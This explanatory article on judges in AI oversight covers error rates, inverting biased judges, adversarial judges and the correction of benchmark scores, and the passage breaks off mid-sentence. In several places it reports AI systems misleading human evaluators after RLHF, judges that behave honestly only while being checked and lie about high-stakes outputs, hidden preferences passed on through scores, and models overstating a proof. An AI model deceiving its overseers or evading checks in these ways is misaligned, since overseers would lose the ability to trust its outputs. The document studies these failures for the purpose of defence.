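# Learning from biased and adversarial judges in AI oversight

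## Judges in AI oversight and the ways they err

AI oversight means finding out whether an AI system does what its developers and users want, and changing the system when it does not. Most of that work depends on judging outputs, such as proofs, programs or medical answers, by accepting them, rejecting them or giving them a score. A judge is any person, model or program whose verdict is used as a score or a reward. A crowd worker who rates chatbot answers is a judge, and so is a ten-line script that compares a number with an answer key.

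Developers rely on judges because correct verdicts are expensive. If a task has an answer key or a set of tests, a simple program can grade the outputs. Otherwise, AI companies have traditionally paid people to compare outputs, then trained a reward model to predict those people's scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes both methods, but reports that the developers dropped the separate reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the model being trained grades outputs itself against written criteria, and needs only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the other production systems that use such criteria.

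According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the dominant way to evaluate language models is to have a language model judge their outputs. The study covers 21 such judges and about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose items have objectively correct answers, the weakest judge was right about 65% of the time and the best about 96%.

### Estimating a model and training one

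When a judge marks a model's answers to many questions, the share it accepts is an estimate of how good the model is. The judge's mistakes distort that estimate, sometimes badly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. On three of the six, they traced 148 of 152 failures to the grader, the question or the answer key, and the other four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key wrote the same quantity as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

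On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists audited and corrected the benchmark. Some of that rise may come from the change in questions, since only 116 of the original 202 remained after the audit. The physicists also checked only questions on which every attempt in an earlier run had been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers that had been rejected but would miss wrong answers that had been accepted.

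A verdict can also become a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question and the judge scores each of them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, the size of the push on answer $i$ depends on its "advantage",

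$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the judge's score and the mean and standard deviation run over the answers to that question. Suppose the judge accepts two answers out of eight. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one, because correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

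### Counting a judge's errors

Two rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Medicine knows the same quantities as sensitivity and one minus specificity, and the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 to sum up a diagnostic test by their difference, now called Youden's index:

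$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Here are six imaginary judges, each faced with 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs.

| Judge | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Usually right | 90 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Usually misleading | 30 | 90 | −0.6 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 100 | −1 |

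Real judges fall throughout the upper half of this table. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic judges in *Checking the Checkers*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50.

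Plain accuracy is a poorer summary because it depends on the mix of outputs. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem on MT-Bench, where judges compare pairs of chatbot answers that human experts have also compared. The judge that did best after a correction for chance agreed with the experts on 85% of the pairs without a tie, but its Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51.

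The always-wrong judge in the bottom row of the table is as useful as a perfect judge to anyone who knows it is always wrong, because they can reverse its verdicts. This is called inversion, and it also works, though less perfectly, for any other judge with a negative J. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). These factors are 3 and 1/7 for the usually-right judge and 1/3 and 7 for the usually-misleading judge, whose verdicts are therefore equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. When J = 0, both factors equal 1, so no number of verdicts changes the odds. If correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, each verdict from the always-right or always-wrong judge supplies one bit of information, while a verdict from the coin-tosser supplies none.

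Inversion requires knowing the sign of J, and verdicts alone are not enough to determine it. In the table, the usually-right judge and the usually-misleading judge each accept 120 of the 200 outputs. Telling them apart requires knowing from another source which outputs are correct.

### Random, systematic, exploitable and adversarial errors

Two judges with the same J can call for quite different treatment, depending on what sets off their errors.

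The chance of a random error depends on whether the output is correct, but on nothing else about the question or the output. For example, an examiner typing marks into a spreadsheet might hit the wrong key once in fifty papers, and no pupil can cause or avoid the slip.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the output. A teacher makes a systematic error by marking "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2". Software makes this kind of error too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

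The systematic errors of language-model judges have changed over time. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of two answers and measured how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 in 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026. Emotional tone and invented citations still sway the newer judges, which also penalize padding, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Consistent judges can also be biased, as Norman and colleagues found with Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave nearly the same verdicts on every repetition but had a marked preference for an answer's position.

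An exploitable error is a systematic false acceptance that the trained model can learn to trigger. For example, if a teacher gives full marks to any essay over four pages, students can learn to get full marks through length alone. The errors of AI judges can be cruder. Gupta and Joshi note that some language-model judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon.

Adversarial errors come from a judge whose verdicts are chosen to mislead whoever uses them. Such errors can depend on anything, including whether someone is currently checking the judge. There is little direct evidence about AI judges that behave like this. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the nearest experiment. A judge model was given a hidden preference for one animal and scored lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small student model. The student never saw the animal's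 name in the judge's instructions and was affected only by the scores. Its own preferences still moved towards that animal in 17 of the 46 usable variants of the experiment. The shift was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. This judge had no plan to deceive anyone, but the result shows that scores alone can pass a judge's preferences to the model it grades.

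### Why training changes the picture

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and also accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. If 2% of incorrect answers open that way and the judge rejects all the others, the flaw adds at most two percentage points to a score in a fixed evaluation, which is too little to worry about. But when a model is trained on the same judge, wrong answers with the phrase earn rewards, become more common, and then earn more rewards. If every answer ends up opening with the phrase, the judge's false positive rate rises from 2% to 100% and its J falls from 0.88 to 0, although the judge itself has not changed.

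In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random and systematic error by how their rates behave during training. Random error rates stay constant, while systematic error rates can change because the model can learn to trigger or avoid the errors. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the judge accepted near misses, and its false positive rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Depending on what triggers them, systematic errors can stall training or ruin the model.

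Human judges are susceptible to the same effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on a reward that stood in for human approval, then asked people to evaluate the results. On programming tasks, approval rose by 14.3% while correctness barely improved, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. An error rate measured on the old model's programs would have greatly underestimated how often evaluators misjudged the new model's programs.

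Some judge errors affect training from the first step but don't show up in an evaluation. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In four of their tests, irrelevant cues such as a fake citation or a claimed majority opinion moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts without changing which answer it preferred. An evaluation that only counts verdicts would miss these shifts, but training that used the probability as the reward would reinforce the cue every time.

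### Trusted labels

Measuring a judge requires outputs with trusted labels, which are verdicts known or assumed to be correct. A calibration set is a sample of outputs that each have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label.

Trusted labels are scarce because few people can supply them. Ansari and colleagues needed physics faculty and graduate researchers, each matched to a subfield, and could still audit only 56 of the 70 problems in the hardest benchmark. Trusted labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded steps in mathematical reasoning.

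A calibration set with $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect outputs, sampled independently, gives an estimate of J with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

For the usually-right judge in the table, 100 outputs of each kind give an estimate of J of about 0.6 ± 0.11 (two standard errors). With only ten of each, the margin grows to ± 0.35. For a judge that is barely better than chance, with a J of 0.1, it takes around 200 of each to be fairly sure that J is positive.

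How far anyone can use a flawed judge therefore depends on three things. The first is what is known about its errors, including their rates, the sign of J, and the features that trigger them. The second is whether the errors change in response to how the verdicts are used, as they do when a model trains on the verdicts or when the judge is hostile. The third is how many trusted labels are available. The spreadsheet examiner is an easy case on all three counts, since a one-time check of a few hundred papers would be enough to measure the examiner's errors. The bribed critic is harder because it could pass the same check and go back to misleading people afterwards.

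### Tasks the judge cannot check

Oversight is hardest when the judge is weak, meaning less capable at the task than the model it evaluates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the field that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. A judge cannot check a task when it can read the output and return a verdict but lacks the knowledge or time to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

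*On The Manin Constant* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the Manin constant conjecture. The conjecture, now proved after being open for over 50 years, states that a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves always equals 1. The models claimed success but had proved only that the number divides a certain other number, a much weaker statement, and it took further rounds of prompting to get a proof of the conjecture itself. A collaborator then ran 12 independent checks with OpenAI and Anthropic models, and all 12 reported no mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that a verification system called OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper that human reviewers and all 12 AI checks had missed.

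If each of the 12 checks had independently had a 50% chance of missing the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 4,000 tries. Either the checks shared a blind spot or each was very unlikely to catch this error, and nothing in their clean reports indicated either problem. Other reviews have also missed errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven preprints from OpenAI in which OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes that the company's internal review had overlooked, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another manuscript, three AI reviews passed a repaired proof that still contained a fatal error.

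Formal proof checkers such as Lean remove part of the difficulty. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so someone still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. Nie's first result would have failed that check. There can also be too much material for judges to check. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI-generated proofs will accumulate faster than people can verify them unless policies and habits change.

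Researchers who study weak judges usually have to create the gap in ability themselves, by having a weaker model judge a stronger one. They use problems with known answers so that they can also check the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses this setup on mathematics problems. Its judge and trained model have similar architectures and training data, and the paper acknowledges that a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in ways that a small model overseeing a larger, similar model does not.

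## Inverting a judge that is usually wrong

A judge that accepts 20% of correct outputs and 70% of incorrect ones has a J of −0.5. If half the outputs are correct, anyone who follows its verdicts is right only 25% of the time. Inverting the verdicts replaces both rates with their complements:

$$\text{TPR}' = 1 - \text{TPR} = 0.8, \qquad \text{FPR}' = 1 - \text{FPR} = 0.3, \qquad J' = -J = 0.5.$$

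After inversion, the user is right 75% of the time. Inversion changes the sign of J but not its size, so the inverted judge still makes errors. It rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 30% of incorrect ones.

An inverted verdict is evidence that the user has to weigh against how common correct outputs are. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct, so the starting odds are 9 to 1. An acceptance from this judge lowers the odds to 18 to 7, so the output is still 72% likely to be correct. A rejection raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%. A user who must accept or reject each output should therefore accept them all. But a user who can keep only a few should pick the ones the judge rejected.

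A judge can be right most of the time and still have a negative J. If 90% of outputs are correct, a judge that accepts 80% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones is right 73% of the time, but its J is −0.1.

Inverting the judge in GRPO training means replacing each reward $r_i$ with $1 - r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. Without this change, training can make the model worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted verdicts. Whenever J was negative, the model's accuracy on new problems fell as training went on. J can also be negative without deliberate corruption, since some language-model judges do worse than chance when a deceptive model argues before them.

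### Finding the sign

The user needs trusted labels to find the sign of J. Take a calibration set of $n$ outputs, half of them correct. The judge agrees with the trusted label when it accepts a correct output or rejects an incorrect one, so the expected agreement rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR}) = \frac{1 + J}{2}.$$

A user who inverts whenever the judge agrees with fewer than half the labels will get the sign wrong only if chance moves the agreement rate by at least $|J|/2$, to the other side of one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, limits the probability of a deviation of size $t$ in one direction to $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $t = |J|/2$ gives

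$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le e^{-nJ^2/2}.$$

To keep this below 5%, $n$ must be at least $2\ln(20)/J^2$, or about $6/J^2$.

| J | Labels needed | Accuracy before inversion | Accuracy after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24 | 25% | 75% |
| −0.2 | 150 | 40% | 60% |
| −0.1 | 600 | 45% | 55% |
| −0.05 | 2,397 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Testing a judge whose J is close to zero takes many labels, and the judge provides little information afterwards. The bound is conservative because it covers every possible pair of rates. An exact calculation for J = −0.2 gives about 70 labels instead of 150.

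The user has to choose $n$ without knowing the size of J. With 150 labels, agreement on 60 or fewer is strong evidence for inverting, because a judge with a J of zero or more would do that badly at most 5% of the time. Agreement on 70 would leave the sign of J in doubt.

The calculation requires a balanced set. In a set with 90% correct outputs, the judge that is right 73% of the time would pass as helpful, although its J is negative. Without a balanced set, the user can estimate the two rates separately and subtract. Errors in the trusted labels also increase the number of labels needed. If 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge, a J of −0.2 appears as −0.12 and the bound rises from 150 labels to about 420.

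### Inverting on some questions only

A judge may mislead on one kind of question and be reliable on the rest. For example, a reviewer secretly paid by a drug company might check 1,000 medical answers, 200 of them about the company's products. Half the answers in each group are correct. The reviewer's J is −0.6 on answers about the company's products and 0.8 on the others.

| User's rule | Right on the company's products (of 200) | Right on the rest (of 800) | Right in total |
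|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every verdict | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Invert every verdict | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Invert only on the company's products | 160 | 720 | 880 |

Inverting every verdict after discovering that the reviewer takes bribes would make the results much worse. The reviewer's overall J is 0.52, and flipping all its verdicts would lose 640 correct decisions to gain 120.

The harm is easier to miss when the overall J is negative, because inverting everything still increases the number of right decisions. If 700 of the 1,000 answers concerned the company's products, J would be −0.18, and inverting everything would raise the number of right decisions from 410 to 590. Inverting only the decisions on the company's products would raise it to 830.

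If class $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the outputs, and every class has the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs, then

$$J = \sum_g w_g J_g, \qquad J_{\text{partial}} = \sum_g w_g |J_g|,$$

where $J_{\text{partial}}$ is what the user gets by inverting exactly those classes with a negative $J_g$. In the overall J, positive and negative classes cancel. A judge with a J of 0.9 on half the questions and −0.9 on the other half has an overall J of zero and looks worthless, but partial inversion recovers the full 0.9.

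Each class needs its own labels. With ten classes, each with a J of 0.2 or −0.2, keeping the chance of getting any sign wrong below 5% takes about 265 labels per class, or 2,650 in all. Searching for classes after collecting the labels is riskier. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.2 everywhere, and someone divides the questions into 100 topics with 20 labels each. In about 13 of the topics, the judge will disagree with the labels more often than it agrees by chance alone, and inverting its verdicts there would make them less accurate.

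The user must also be able to recognise the class before knowing the right answer. Anyone can see whether a question mentions the company's drug. But if the reviewer lied only about answers that would lead to lawsuits five years later, the user could not tell which verdicts to flip.

### A judge who knows the rule

A judge that wants to mislead and knows the user can invert its verdicts gains nothing by lying every time, because the user can recover the truth from consistent lies. It does better to make its verdicts independent of correctness, for instance by lying about a randomly chosen half of the outputs. Both rates are then 50%, J is zero, and following the judge works no better than inverting it.

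If half the outputs are correct, a user can guard against an adversarial judge by tossing a coin for each output to decide whether to follow or invert the verdict. The user will then be right half the time on average, whatever the judge does. So a competent adversary's verdicts are not guaranteed to help, but a user who is free to ignore them need not be worse off for having them.

When most outputs are correct, a judge can fail to improve the user's decisions even if J is above 0. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct and wrongly accepting costs the same as wrongly rejecting. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones has a J of 0.8, but half of the outputs it rejects are correct, so the user would do just as well by accepting everything.

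The main danger is that a user will trust a measurement the judge has manipulated. A judge that recognises the calibration set can answer honestly there and lie afterwards. Mixing secret checks into ordinary use makes this harder, but a patient adversary can still lie selectively. It might judge 99 trivial programs honestly and lie about the one that controls payments. A count of errors would show a nearly perfect judge, because J weights all outputs equally even though some errors do much more damage than others. High-stakes outputs therefore need to be treated as a separate class, with their own trusted labels.

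Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, worked out when a user should ignore a whole panel of experts. In their model, the honest experts all have the same true and false positive rates, though their errors may be correlated in any way. The adversaries know the right answer, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. The user knows how many adversaries there are but not who they are, and must combine the reports into a probability. Guo and Kong looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the user's extra error compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are correlated.

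If the error is the distance between the probability and the truth, and there are $k$ adversaries, the best rule is to discard the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and average the rest, much as some sports do with judges' scores. This holds only up to a certain share of adversaries, and beyond it the best rule is a constant that ignores the reports altogether. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, their condition simplifies to

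$$\frac{k}{n} \le \frac{J}{1 + J},$$

where $n$ is the size of the panel and J belongs to the honest experts. With a J of 0.6, the panel is worth hearing until 37.5% of it is hostile. With a J of 0.2, the limit is about 17%. A panel consisting of one hostile judge is beyond any limit, which agrees with the coin-tossing argument. Larger panels also give the user a chance to find hostile members through their disagreements with the others.

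Knowing the sign of J is not always enough, even with honest experts. Guo and Kong also considered squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. If the user knows that J is positive but doesn't know the two rates, the forecast with the best worst-case result under this measure is the probability the user started with, because the sign shows which way a report should move the forecast but not how far.

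### Can the bias be inferred from the verdicts?

Trusted labels determine the sign of J when there is a fact to check. They are harder to get when the question is what a person wants, because that person's own judgment is usually the standard. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that people get what they want would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. The sensible explanation is that students underestimate how long papers take, but the observer has to know this already.

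Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no observer, however clever, can work out what a person values from their behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. The resulting behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. The observer has to recover $R$ and already knows $\pi$ completely, so more data cannot help.

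The behaviour rules out no reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of its input, and the pair fits the behaviour perfectly. So whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

Scientists normally escape such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and find that it favours absurd explanations. Three of them fit any behaviour:

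- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action.

Each of these can be written as little more than a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code. No other explanation can be much shorter, because it must also contain enough information to generate the behaviour.

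Simplicity also fails to determine the sign of the reward function. If we negate the reward function and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple as the old one. For example, an examiner who passes only bad essays might want to pass good ones but misjudge every essay, or might judge them accurately and want to pass bad ones. This is the same inversion problem, except that there are no known correct answers to check against.

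Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple procedure for separating values from mistakes.

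This is the weakest part of the argument. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest available. If people do act by applying a planner to their values, the shortest description of their behaviour may include those values, and the "acts by rote" explanation would have to contain the sensible one plus a little extra. The conjecture's supporting arguments would also apply to physics, where one could posit an empty starting state and "laws" that list every event, but few physicists would give up on simple theories for that reason.

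The objection doesn't solve the observer's problem. A physicist can accept an odd division between laws and starting conditions as long as the predictions are right, but a system that acts on a person's values needs the division itself to be right. The reversed pair also remains a candidate. It is at most two minus signs longer, and even that difference depends on the programming language used to measure it.

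Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or rationality, which observation cannot supply. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) raises the hopeful possibility that a few labelled examples would be enough. Once a system had learned from them roughly what a bias is, it could use psychology papers and novels as information about human values. The paper also raises the pessimistic possibility that values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The system would then treat psychology papers as more human behaviour to predict, and greater intelligence would not help.

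### What an extra assumption can buy

Shah and colleagues tested how well a few assumptions work. They simulated 12 kinds of agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, seeking rewards in small grid worlds. They trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned, then measured how much reward one could collect by planning with the inferred values.

These methods all assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough by itself, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves just like one that minimises its negative. One method adds the assumption that the agent is close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate ideal agents. It reached 86.4% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 2.6% without that initial training. Another method reached 89.5% by using known rewards, which serve as trusted labels,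 for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations.

Both results were higher than those from the same kind of network trained to assume that the agent was perfectly rational (67.0%) or rational with random slips (79.7%). But the network was an imperfect planner, and in some cases its planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For the six kinds of agent without random slips, an exact planner that assumed perfect rationality did better than either learned planner. The exact planner failed badly for some of the other kinds, reaching less than 9% for two of them.

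Assuming that the agent is close to optimal means assuming that J is positive. That is reasonable for people navigating a grid, but it would give exactly the wrong answer for a judge that is usually wrong.

The same issue arises when reward models learn from people's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such data, makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depend on the difference between the answers' values, $r_a - r_b$. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the formula for how well the annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a test with annotators who were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

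The added assumption is an estimate of the annotator's reliability. A simple version of such an adjustment shows why the comparisons alone cannot provide it:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_a - r_b)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability, and a negative $\beta$ means the annotator tends to choose the worse answer. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine which version is true.

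*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that we know what the evaluator believes the AI system did. It begins with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If we know they believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can count their approval in favour of grasping, which is what they meant to reward.

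In Lang and Forré's theory, a list of numbers describes the features of each behaviour, and the evaluator has a fixed but unknown weight for each feature. The true value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of its actual features, while the feedback is the weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes it has. Given both lists and the feedback, one can solve for the weights. They prove that the feedback determines the true value of every behaviour if each actual list of features is a combination of the believed lists. This avoids the impossibility result because the evaluator's errors are now known.

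In one of their examples, an evaluator gives working code +2 and a security flaw −5. A working program with a flaw that the evaluator overlooks gets +2. If the evaluator overlooks every flaw, the feedback is compatible with any weight for flaws, including a positive one, and a system trained on the inferred values might add flaws on purpose. One similar program in which the evaluator notices the flaw is enough to fix this. That program gets −3, which reveals the weight of −5, and the first program's score can then be corrected from +2 to −3 without asking the evaluator again.

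The correction requires someone to know that the first program has a flaw and that the evaluator missed it, and finding this out is much of what makes oversight difficult. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they report no experiments. Mistakes in the belief model cause mistakes in the inferred values. If the modeller wrongly thinks that the evaluator saw the flaw in the first program, the modeller will infer from the score of +2 that the evaluator does not mind security flaws at all.

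## Correcting a biased judge's average scores

Often a user only needs to know how many outputs are correct, not which ones, as with a benchmark score. The user can then leave the judge's individual verdicts as they are and correct only their average.

Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct, and let $p$ be the share that the judge accepts. The accepted outputs are a mixture of correct ones, which the judge accepts at its true positive rate, and incorrect ones, which it accepts at its false positive rate:

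$$p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J\theta.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

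A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.6. If it accepts 60% of a model's outputs, the model's true accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. As a check, the judge would accept 45 of 50 correct outputs and 15 of 50 incorrect ones, which is 60 out of 100.

The correction also works on a misleading judge. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.3, the FPR is 0.7 and J is −0.5. If this judge accepts 40% of outputs, the true accuracy is (0.4 − 0.7)/(−0.5), or 60%. The negative sign of J accounts for the reversal, so the user does not have to flip the judge's verdicts first. The formula fails only when J is zero, because the judge then accepts the same share of outputs however good the model is.

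A raw score can be too high for one model and too low for another. The first judge would give 30% to a model that is always wrong and 90% to one that is always right, and its score is correct only for a model that is right 75% of the time. It also shrinks differences between models, so a ten-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only six points.

### How precise the corrected score is

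In practice the user has to estimate $p$ from $N$ judged outputs, and the two rates from a calibration set with $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect outputs. All three estimates contain sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine the errors into an approximate variance for the corrected score:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}\right].$$

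A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. Their full version adds small adjustments for small samples. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, which costs little. The other two come from the calibration set, so extra verdicts don't reduce them. With the 0.9/0.7 judge, 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, a corrected score of 50% has a margin of ±10.3 percentage points. Unlimited verdicts would only reduce that to ±8.9.

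The factor $1/J^2$ arises because the judge compresses the scale from 0–100% into a range of width J. Stretching it back multiplies every sampling error by 1/J, and so multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$. The variance grows only roughly as $1/J^2$ because the terms in the bracket change too. With unlimited verdicts, 100 labels of each kind and a true accuracy of 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of output (J = 0.6) gives a margin of ±9.2 points. One that is right 60% of the time (J = 0.2) gives ±34 points. The variance is 13.5 times as large, with a factor of 9 from J and another 1.5 because estimates of rates near one half have larger sampling errors.

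Lee and colleagues simulated the 0.9/0.7 judge 10,000 times at each of 21 accuracy levels, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels.

Correcting a judge's scores with a very small calibration set can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. On the film dataset MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

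The user can sometimes choose how many labels of each kind to collect, for instance by drawing on answers that experts have already graded. Equal numbers are then rarely best. If most of a model's outputs are correct, an error in the TPR does more damage than an error in the FPR, so the correct class deserves more labels. So does the class on which the judge makes more mistakes. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labels of each kind, use them for a first estimate of the rates, and then split the whole budget according to

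$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}.$$

The rule is an approximation for judges that are nearly always right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 85% of all outputs, the rule assigns 153 of 200 labels to correct outputs and 47 to incorrect ones. With unlimited verdicts, this reduces the margin of error from ±9.1 points under an even split to ±7.5. If the judge accepts 60%, the rule assigns 93 labels to correct outputs and 107 to incorrect ones, which barely changes the margin.

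Someone with 200 trusted labels could ignore the judge and use them to grade 200 of the model's own outputs. At a true accuracy of 50%, the margin would be ±6.9 points, which is better than the ±8.9 from calibrating this judge and letting it grade unlimited outputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge is better than using the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be right at least 85% of the time (J above 0.71). Even a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the requirements, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

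### Using the labels twice

The Rogan–Gladen correction wastes information. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the model's own work, the share of them that is correct is already an estimate of $\theta$, but the correction uses them only to learn about the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both purposes. It takes the judge's average over many outputs and subtracts the amount by which the judge overscored the labelled ones:

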